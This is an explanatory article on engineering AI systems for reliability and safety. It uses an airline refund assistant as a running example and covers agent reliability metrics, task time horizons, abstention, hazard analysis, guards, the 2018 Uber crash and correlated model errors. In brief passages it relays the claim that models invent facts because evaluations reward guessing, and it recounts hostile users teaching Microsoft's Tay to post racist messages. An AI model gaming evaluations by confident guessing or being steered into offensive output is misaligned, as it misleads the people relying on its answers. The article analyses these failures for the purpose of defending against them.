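An update that makes a model more accurate can still leave its users less able to catch its errors. Suppose call-centre staff review the assistant's refund decisions. Over several months they learn that it handles weather cancellations well but makes mistakes on flights operated by partner airlines, so they concentrate on the partner flights. An update then halves the total number of errors, but most of the remaining ones concern weather cancellations, which the staff now check less closely.

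Joshua Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for a related problem, in which expert users cannot explain why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old version for the same input. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that users' reliance on an AI system is often justified by their experience of how it behaves, and that an unannounced change can remove this justification. The information users need may not exist, may be in documents they cannot reach in time, or may be too technical for them to use.

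Users need to understand a change in the model's answers well enough to act on it. Ferrario and Hatherley do not require an account of the model's internal workings, which nobody could fully give even for the old answers. A note telling staff that weather refunds now need checking, with two or three examples, might be enough.

They propose that a system's owner measure several aspects of its performance, set levels that determine whether it may stay in use, and tell users about changes within a level that exceed a set threshold. For example, the airline might require 90% accuracy on each type of refund and alert staff whenever accuracy on any type falls by at least three percentage points. If accuracy fell from 97% to 93%, the assistant would stay in service, but staff would be alerted. They reject announcing every update because users would stop reading the announcements, and they reject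 halting updates because a frozen system gradually becomes outdated as the world changes.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but many smaller changes that the Act permits can also affect how far people should rely on the system's output. Ferrario and Hatherley's thresholds are meant for those smaller changes. They concede that no single method determines the right measures and limits, so the airline would have to choose and justify its own.

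## Reliability: how often the service is correct

An assistant can be up all year and still pay the wrong refunds. Its reliability over a period *t* is the chance that it gets through the period without a failure. If failures occur at a constant average rate, that chance is

*R*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/MTTF)

where MTTF is the mean time to failure. If the airline's assistant runs for 199 hours on average before an outage, it has an 89% chance of getting through a day without one.

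Outages can be measured by the hour, but mistakes depend more on the number of requests, since the assistant has few chances to make one on a quiet night. If each request independently has a probability *q* of a wrong action, the chance that *n* requests all go right is (1 − *q*)^*n*. An assistant that just meets the airline's limit of 1 wrong action per 1,000 requests has only a 37% chance of handling 1,000 requests without one, so the airline should expect wrong actions regularly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that the natural unit for other systems may be miles driven or tool calls.

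### What a reliability claim must include

According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence.

The definition of failure has to cover both the result and how the system reached it. Suppose the assistant pays a correct refund of $320 after reading an outdated policy page that happens to give the same amount as the current one. In the terminology of faults and errors, this is an error that caused no failure, but the paper counts a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure. The airline has good reason to record such cases, because the next customer may have a fare for which the two pages give different amounts.

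An assistant's reliability can change from day to day with its operating conditions. Suppose an assistant gets 0.1% of baggage questions and 3% of refund requests wrong. On an ordinary day, when 5% of requests concern refunds and the rest concern baggage, it makes about 2.5 mistakes per 1,000 requests. During a storm, when 60% concern refunds, it makes about 18 per 1,000.

Average accuracy, the share of test tasks a system gets right, is weak evidence of reliability by itself. It depends on the mix of tasks in the test and usually comes from a single attempt at each task, in one wording. A score of 90% could mean that the assistant always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, or that it fails on any task one time in ten. The airline could send a known tenth of the tasks to its staff, but it could not do this if any task might fail.

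### When every step has to succeed

A refund takes many steps. The assistant has to identify the customer, find the booking, read the fare conditions, work out the amount and send the payment order. If a task has 20 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For the whole task to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 20,000 attempts.

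Steps are seldom independent, but with 20 steps at 99% each, the chance that all succeed must lie between 80% and 99%, however the failures are related. It is 80% if no two steps ever fail in the same run and 99% if all the failures fall in the same runs. Assuming independence gives about 82%, which is close to the worst case, whereas for the airline's two model providers independence was the favourable assumption.

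The larger uncertainty is whether the agent can recover from its mistakes. If it noticed and corrected half of them before they did any damage, each step would in effect succeed 99.5% of the time and the whole task 90% of the time. But the 99% figure may be too high late in a long task, when the agent has more text to keep track of.

### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the most detailed attempt to measure these properties separately from accuracy, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They accept the classical definition of reliability but argue that nobody can yet apply it to general-purpose agents, because these agents may encounter any web page, tool or instruction and the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure. They offer their measures as a working substitute.

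The revised version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers, which the agent finds by browsing the web, running code and reading files. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates customer service, and its airline tasks closely resemble the assistant's work. A simulated customer asks for a booking or a cancellation, and the agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

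Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where possible. Some variation remained, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers can change the output.

*Consistency* is whether repeated attempts turn out the same way. If *p̂* is the share of successful runs on a task, the outcome consistency for that task is

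*C* = (2*p̂* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it approaches 0 as successes and failures become equally common. An assistant that refused every valid refund would therefore be perfectly consistent. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. A developer who reports the best of several attempts is reporting something close to the higher figure, while a customer with one refund to claim cares about what happens on a single attempt.

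The preprint used a formula that gave zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed, so the agent with 4 successes in 5 would have scored 0. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, explains the correction and credits four readers with spotting the mistake. The corrected score is still slightly too high for erratic agents. With only five runs, an agent with a random 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, because some of its runs would agree by luck.

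The researchers also compared an agent's runs by the actions it took, the order in which it took them, and the money and time it used.

*Robustness* is how well an agent maintains its accuracy when conditions change. The score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues made three kinds of change. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They altered the format of data and tools, for example by turning 14:00 into 2:00 PM. They also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into calls to tools and other software, with probability 0.2 per call.

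The fault test is milder than that probability suggests because, in the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding, so all three fail only about a tenth of the time, and about 2% of calls would return a lasting fault to the agent. An agent that made ten calls would get at least one lasting fault in roughly a fifth of its runs.

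*Predictability* is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration compares those ratings with how often the agent was right:

*P*cal = 1 − Σ (*n_b*/*N*) |*ȳ_b* − *c̄_b*|

Here the *N* answers are grouped by confidence. Group *b* contains *n_b* answers with average confidence *c̄_b*, and *ȳ_b* is the share of them that were right. Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, and gives 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the average gap is 7.5 points and the calibration score is 0.925.

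An assistant that was right 75% of the time and reported 75% confidence on every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but staff could not use its ratings to decide which answers to check. Discrimination measures whether they could:

*P*AUROC = (pairs in which the success has the higher confidence) / (all pairs of one success and one failure)

Suppose two correct answers have confidence ratings of 95 and 70, and two wrong answers have ratings of 80 and 40. Of the four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, the correct answer has the higher rating in three, for a score of 0.75. Confidence ratings unrelated to correctness score about 0.5.

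The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, a measure of predictability that penalises poor calibration and poor discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because a system with a good average could still, on rare occasions, fail disastrously. The next section covers the severity of failures.

### Results for the 15 models

In the Princeton study, accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models in the study, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although they were noticeably more accurate.

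The measures change unevenly across three of the models on the 26 airline tasks. The figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
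| Robustness to paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku failed about four-fifths of the time and still scored 0.70 for overall reliability. It failed consistently, and rewording the tasks did not lower its already poor accuracy. In engineering terms, a service that is usually wrong is unreliable, so the overall score does not measure how likely the service is to be correct, and the separate measures are more informative. The way the score is calculated also helps explain why reliability seems to improve so slowly. Averaged over both sets of tasks, accuracy across the 15 models ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, partly because even weak models score well for robustness.

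Rabanser and colleagues found that agents remained inconsistent. Agents able to solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways of approaching a task, which increases the variation between runs. Agents also tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. For GPT-5.5, outcome consistency was 0.83 on the airline tasks but only 0.60 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. If the model had been equally likely to succeed on every airline task, at its average rate of 79.5%, its consistency on them would have been only about 0.35 over many runs. The actual score was higher because its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, which is easier for an airline to manage.

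Most agents coped well with injected faults and altered data formats, but some coped much worse with changes in wording. When the wording changed, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several dropped sharply on GAIA, perhaps because an agent that misreads a question about the open web can stray far from the task. The tools in a booking system give an agent fewer ways to go wrong. The agents encountered few faults, so their success in handling them is less reassuring.

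Calibration improved most clearly, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where it fell in some of the newest models. These models had become better at estimating how often they would be right overall, but not at identifying which answers were wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and that they tested only one well-performing scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. Other scaffolds might give quite different results. Running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be in applications that need a higher temperature. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and the study did not test deliberate attacks.

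### Whether better models will make these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making models more accurate guarantees reliability only if accuracy becomes perfect. An agent that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Short of that, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues add that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tasks as models improve.

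The reply is strong for an agent that is right 80% of the time, but it weakens as accuracy rises, because the formula leaves less room for inconsistency. An agent that succeeds in 99.9% of runs must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.996. If the airline could establish that its assistant met the limit of 1 wrong action per 1,000 requests, a separate consistency score would add almost no information. Robustness would still matter, because accuracy on one set of wordings doesn't guarantee accuracy on the wordings customers use.

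Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that more reliability, in their sense, is sometimes worse. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but nearly useless. They advise owners to weight or drop measures to suit the application. The airline could let the assistant vary the order of its database searches but not its refund decisions.

### Task horizons at 50% and 80%

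Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, look at how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the corresponding length for tasks it completes four times in five. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

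*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the fall. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h*/4^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a shallower curve widens the gap.

In January, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

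The model fails half the time on 16-hour tasks. With *β* set to 1 for illustration, it would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99.9% horizon of about one minute. If failure were equally likely in every minute of work, those horizons would be about 5 hours and 83 seconds. These figures are calculated from assumed curves and are not METR's estimates, and success rates near 50% are weak evidence of how any curve behaves at very high success rates. The calculations still show how much shorter a task may have to be before a model meets a limit like the airline's.

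A horizon also averages over tasks. A model could reach 80% by always completing four tasks out of five and always failing the fifth, or by completing each task four times in five, and its horizon would be the same. The tasks in the original work also all involved software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that AI ability varies greatly between types of task, so a horizon measured on programming is poor evidence of how reliably a model handles refunds.

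Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equal in difficulty for the AI systems. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This makes the gap between the two horizons hard to interpret, because a small change in success rate could shift an 80% horizon between 2 and 30 minutes by many minutes.

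Performance at work may also differ from performance on tests. Using OpenAI's data on its own internal work, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon there grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He attributes the difference to real work being messier than tests, whose designers favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Naam is a commentator, and his data come from very few companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure even as they grew.

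### Abstaining and referring cases to staff

An assistant can make fewer wrong decisions by abstaining or referring the customer to a person when it lacks the information to decide. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts this as reliable behaviour. Doing so lowers coverage, the share of requests that the assistant handles alone.

Suppose the assistant would get 20 of 1,000 requests wrong, and the airline tells it to refer the 100 it is least confident about to staff. If those include 16 of the 20 mistakes, the assistant handles the other 900 with 4 mistakes, and its error rate falls from 2% to about 0.4%. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 100 referrals will include about 2 of the mistakes, leaving about 18 in 900, which is still 2%. The airline would then pay staff to handle 100 requests without making the assistant more reliable. Staff make mistakes too.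 If they got one of the 100 wrong, customers in the first case would experience 5 mistakes in total.

Discrimination therefore determines whether abstention works. Rabanser and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage for each model. On GAIA, most models could raise their accuracy modestly by declining the questions to which they gave the lowest confidence ratings. On τ-bench, most did no better than declining at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The airline's assistant does work similar to the tasks in τ-bench, so its owners should test its confidence ratings before relying on them. They would also have to collect each rating after the assistant drafts a payment but before it pays, whereas the researchers collected ratings only after the task was finished.

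The airline could instead have the assistant draft each decision three times and refer the case if the drafts disagree. This would triple the cost of drafting and would miss mistakes the assistant makes every time, such as those caused by an out-of-date policy page. The airline could also refer all refunds of a type the assistant often gets wrong, which requires no confidence rating.

Many tests discourage models from declining to answer. In a post collected in Princeton's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*, Sayash Kapoor, one of the study's researchers, relays OpenAI's claim that language models keep inventing facts because evaluations reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only raise the score. An airline, however, can lose money when its assistant is wrong. If referring a case to a person costs $5 of staff time and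 a wrong payment costs $320, the assistant should act alone only when its chance of being wrong is below 5/320, or about 1.6%. It should therefore refer a case even when it is 95% sure.

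## Safety: keeping failures from causing serious harm

An airline can estimate the cost of ordinary wrong refunds because they happen often enough to count. Safety concerns rarer failures that do far more damage. Bloomfield and Rushby use the common definition of risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. For a harm of a given severity, limiting the risk means limiting how often it occurs.

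Multiplying a failure's probability by its cost gives an average loss, which can hide a catastrophe. Suppose one fault makes the airline's assistant overpay by $5 in one request out of 100. Another fault appears once in 10 million requests and makes the assistant misread a weather notice and refund a whole day's flights, at a cost of $500,000. Each fault costs an average of five cents per request. At a million requests a year, the small overpayments cost the airline about $50,000 a year. The mass refund costs nothing in about nine years out of ten, so a year without one is little evidence that the fault is absent. The average also leaves out the harm to passengers, who would lose their flights because each refund cancels a ticket.

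### Finding the hazards

A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Designers list the hazards, change the design to eliminate or reduce each one, and then check the new design for hazards the changes introduced. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, designers who cannot remove the fuel and sources of ignition for a fire can add a fire suppression system, but then they have to consider what happens if that system fails. Similarly, staff approval protects the airline against large wrong refunds until busy staff start approving them without reading them. Designers also try to keep safety-critical functions in a small, separate part of the system, because complexity causes faults and makes them harder to find.

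One common method is HAZOP, a hazard and operability study. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) dates it to the 1970s and notes its wide use in the process industries. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts it to systems with learned parts. A team divides the system into elements called nodes and lists each node's attributes, such as the amount and timing of a payment. It then combines the attributes with guide words such as "no", "more" and "other than" to imagine how the node might depart from its intended behaviour. For each departure, the team considers possible consequences and safeguards.

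Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI output may need new guide words, such as "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive". The last three rows below apply them to the assistant's handling of refunds.

| Guide word | Possible deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | The assistant promises a refund but sends no payment order | The customer waits for money that never comes |
| More | The order is for $3,200 instead of $320 | The airline loses $2,880 |
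| As well as | The order cancels the return flight as well as the outbound one | The customer is stranded abroad |
| Other than | The money goes to another customer | The airline pays twice |
| Is a lie | The assistant denies that a cash refund is available | The customer gives up money she is owed |
| Is biased | Customers who write poor English get vouchers more often than cash | Some customers lose out, though each case looks normal |
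| Is offensive | The assistant jokes about a cancellation caused by a death | A bereaved customer suffers further distress |

The results of a HAZOP analysis depend heavily on the team doing it. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* warns that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and that the number of combinations can become unmanageable. For example, a system with ten nodes, four attributes per node and ten guide words has 400 possible deviations and almost 80,000 possible pairs.

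Analysts can also ask how an incompetent or malicious person would behave in the AI system's place, or when interacting with it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations with the public on Twitter, and in less than a day hostile users had taught it to post racist messages. Bloomfield and Rushby say that Microsoft should have anticipated this hazard. They think hazard analysis is feasible for systems with a specific function, though it may need new methods. They consider it harder for general-purpose models.

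### Harm from parts that work

HAZOP assumes that problems begin with a deviation from the intended design. But some accidents happen because parts that all meet their own requirements interact in a way nobody foresaw. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and takes the wrong action, even though no component appears to have failed on its own.

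The airline could have a similar accident. A customer asks for a $700 refund in the morning, then changes her mind, and a call-centre clerk moves her to a later flight. In the afternoon a supervisor approves the refund, because the approval screen still shows the morning's request. The payment tool pays the refund and cancels her ticket, and the customer discovers at the airport that she has no seat.

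System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding interactions of this kind. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises its steps. The airline's analysts would first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a stranded passenger, and the hazards that could cause them, such as cancelling a ticket that its owner still wants. They would then diagram who or what can give each command and what information comes back. The diagram would show that the clerk and the supervisor can both change the same booking without seeing each other's work.

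Next, the analysts would ask whether each command could be dangerous if given, omitted, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. For example, approving a refund after the booking has changed is dangerous. They would then look for reasons someone might do this, and find that the screen does not update. To address this, they could add a requirement that the payment tool reject any approval based on an earlier version of the booking.

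Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a machine-learning system that monitors prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases they found previously unrecognised hazards in how the technology interacted with people and institutions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that assist with safety analysis. One hazard it identifies is a tool emailing a report before validation errors are resolved. STPA can therefore reveal hazards, but analysts cannot tell from a longer list how many they have missed.

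### How rare a serious failure should be

Commercial aviation has one of the strictest targets. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Together, those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. The failure rate must therefore be no higher than about 10^−9 per hour, or one failure in a billion hours.

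In the United States, cars have slightly more than 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. If self-driving cars had to be ten times safer, the limit would be about one per billion miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 3 × 10^−8 per hour, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at around 10^−7. The public may demand more. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that even a tenth of Germany's roughly 3,200 annual traffic deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. Bloomfield and Rushby infer that self-driving cars might have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, a target at least as strict as the one for aviation.

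They say that a failure rate of 10^−3 needs weak assurance, 10^−6 modest assurance and 10^−9 strong assurance, and suggest that claims about existential risk might call for 10^−12. They consider these figures speculative because the right target depends on how many systems are in use, how often people use them and how much harm a failure does. If the airline's assistant makes an unapproved refund above $500 once in a million requests and handles a million requests a year, the airline should expect about one such refund a year. To reduce the chance of even one in a year to about one in ten, it would need a rate of 10^−7. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest targets, as the section on validation explains.

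*Dependable AI*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes two other standards for automated vehicles. One, a positive risk balance, requires the vehicle to endanger people less than a human driver would. The other requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the manufacturer must show that it has done everything it reasonably can to reduce the risk. A car slightly safer than a human driver would meet the first standard but fail the second if its manufacturer had left out a cheap and effective improvement.

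### How much credit to give the AI component

The airline can reduce wrong payments by improving the assistant or by blocking its bad orders. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first approach the "trustworthiness" perspective and the second the "dependability" perspective, using both words more narrowly than usual. The two differ in how much the safety argument relies on the AI component. In the pure dependability perspective, it relies only on conventional guards, while in the pure trustworthiness perspective it relies fully on the AI component, based on careful training, testing and guardrails built into the model.

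Suppose a guard misses one in every 1,000 bad payment orders. If the airline assumes nothing about the assistant's reliability, it must allow for every order being bad and can claim only that at most one order in 1,000 will result in a wrong payment. If it has evidence that at most one order in 100 is bad, it can claim at most one wrong payment in 100,000 orders. This second claim also assumes that the guard catches the assistant's mistakes as well as it catches other bad orders.

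The main argument for giving learned models little credit is that they are opaque. Guardrails inside a model also depend on the model's interpretation of a situation, so one misunderstanding can cause both to fail. Bloomfield and Rushby expect better models to make fewer minor mistakes but see little reason to expect significantly fewer serious ones. They also fear that developers who come to trust better models will remove external checks. Their approach resembles the way engineers already use bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

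The argument for the trustworthiness perspective is that guards have limits too. A conventional program can check the amount of a refund, but it cannot judge whether the assistant gave good advice about a missed connection. For that, a better model may offer more protection than a crude guard. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives have merit and that statistically valid testing may be enough where only modest confidence is needed. But they say advocates of trustworthiness often underestimate the possible harm and the confidence needed. For example, some developers speak of existential risk but rely on red teams (groups that try to provoke bad behaviour), which provide much weaker evidence than aircraft software requires.

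Most systems belong somewhere between the two extremes, and a single system's functions can belong in different places. The airline can give its assistant almost no credit for payments, because a guard can check every order. It can give the assistant more credit for travel advice, where it has to rely on the model to be right.

### How a guard works

Suppose the assistant orders a $320 refund on a discount fare. The payment tool holds the order while the guard looks up the booking. The guard finds that the customer paid $320, the fare is non-refundable and the flight is still operating. These facts form its local model, a representation of the current situation. The guard also has a domain model, which describes how the relevant part of the world works. Here, the domain model is a set of rules, including one that a refund may not exceed the amount paid.

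The guard checks the order against both models and finds that the fare conditions do not allow the payment. It overrides the assistant and leaves the system in a safe state, in which no money moves, the booking stays unchanged and the case goes to a clerk. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends using independent checks that an agent cannot waive and restricting the agent's authority as if the agent were an untrusted account. Fraunhofer IESE considers such overrides particularly important for AI that continues to learn in use, because its designers may not be able to predict what data it will learn from.

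Like human approval, a guard can delay valid refunds, and its false alarms can outnumber the real ones. Suppose the assistant orders 50,000 refunds a year, of which 50 are wrong. A guard that catches 49 of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the valid refunds would block about 550 in total, more than 90% of them valid. Staff who see so many false alarms may stop checking them carefully.

A guard also needs accurate information about its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set volume of airspace. A conventional navigation system can determine the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Neither uses machine learning, so engineers can assure the guard with established methods.

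A self-driving car is harder to guard. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit a pedestrian, but it needs the pedestrian's location, which usually has to come from learned perception. If the perception system misses the pedestrian, the guard may allow a fatal manoeuvre. A simpler guard could brake for any object ahead, but it might stop the car unnecessarily, and braking does not prevent every kind of accident. The American Automobile Association tested existing automatic emergency brakes and found them ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. Designers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by changing the task, for instance by running a shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it would not need such sophisticated perception.

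### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the automated driving system had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
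| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
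| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it predicted her path without using her previous positions, so its predictions did not reflect her steady movement across the road. The car still had time to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet away and travelling at about 45 miles an hour. Braking within the system's own limits would have stopped it in roughly 140 feet.

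When the system detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had included this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system gave the human operator no warning during that second, although the design relied on her to intervene. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. By the end of the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the force of a crash. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour.

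The system reported no sensor or system failure. A guard that checked the car's plans against the same predictions would have found no conflict for most of those five seconds. Volvo had built the car with its own collision-avoidance system, but that system was off, as designed, during tests of Uber's software.

Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber already knew the details of the accident when it made this claim. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers now have better ways of combining sensor data, but that nobody knows how to assure the behavior of these methods.

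### Layers of protection

A simple guard is more acceptable if it seldom has to act. Nuclear power stations achieve this with several layers. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. The safety argument depends on the shutdown system, while the limitation system reduces the number of disruptive shutdowns.

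Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. Suppose the main AI system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A conventional emergency guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A second, more cautious AI system could change lanes earlier, so the emergency guard wouldn't have to act. Nobody can strongly assure this second system, but the safety argument doesn't depend on it. It needs its own perception, because if both AI systems used the same local model, neither would react to an object missing from it.

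### Redundancy and common failures

Suppose two components must both fail before harm occurs, and each fails once in 10,000 requests. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same request with probability

10^−4 × 10^−4 = 10^−8

or once in 100 million requests. Now suppose that 1% of the first component's failures involve a case that also defeats the second. The probability becomes approximately

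10^−4 × 0.01 = 10^−6

which is 100 times higher. Making the second component more reliable in other cases would then hardly help.

The 1% would be difficult to verify because the first component would need about a million requests to produce 100 failures, and only about one of those would also cause the second to fail. Bloomfield and Rushby say no feasible test can establish full independence, though tests can support modest confidence in it or reveal that it is absent. Some situations are hard for any system. In San Francisco, a human driver's car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving taxi operated by Cruise. Test designers would probably not have included such an event in the tests for any component.

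Long before language models, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written by separate teams often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that 12 language models had written for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the improvement expected if the failures had been independent. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of instructions, but programs from different models still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

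Models also make the same mistakes in other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, better models may catch fewer of one another's errors than their accuracy suggests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting a system's providers may overstate its diversity.

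Retraining the same model doesn't add much diversity either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two AI judges built from one base model and trained from different random starting points. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge increased the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

The strength of the correlation varies with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Unpredictable events may explain part of the models' correlation, because they surprise every forecaster. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found lower correlations, from about 0.38 to 0.65, in which problems they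 got right. It concludes that combining models could still make a system more robust.

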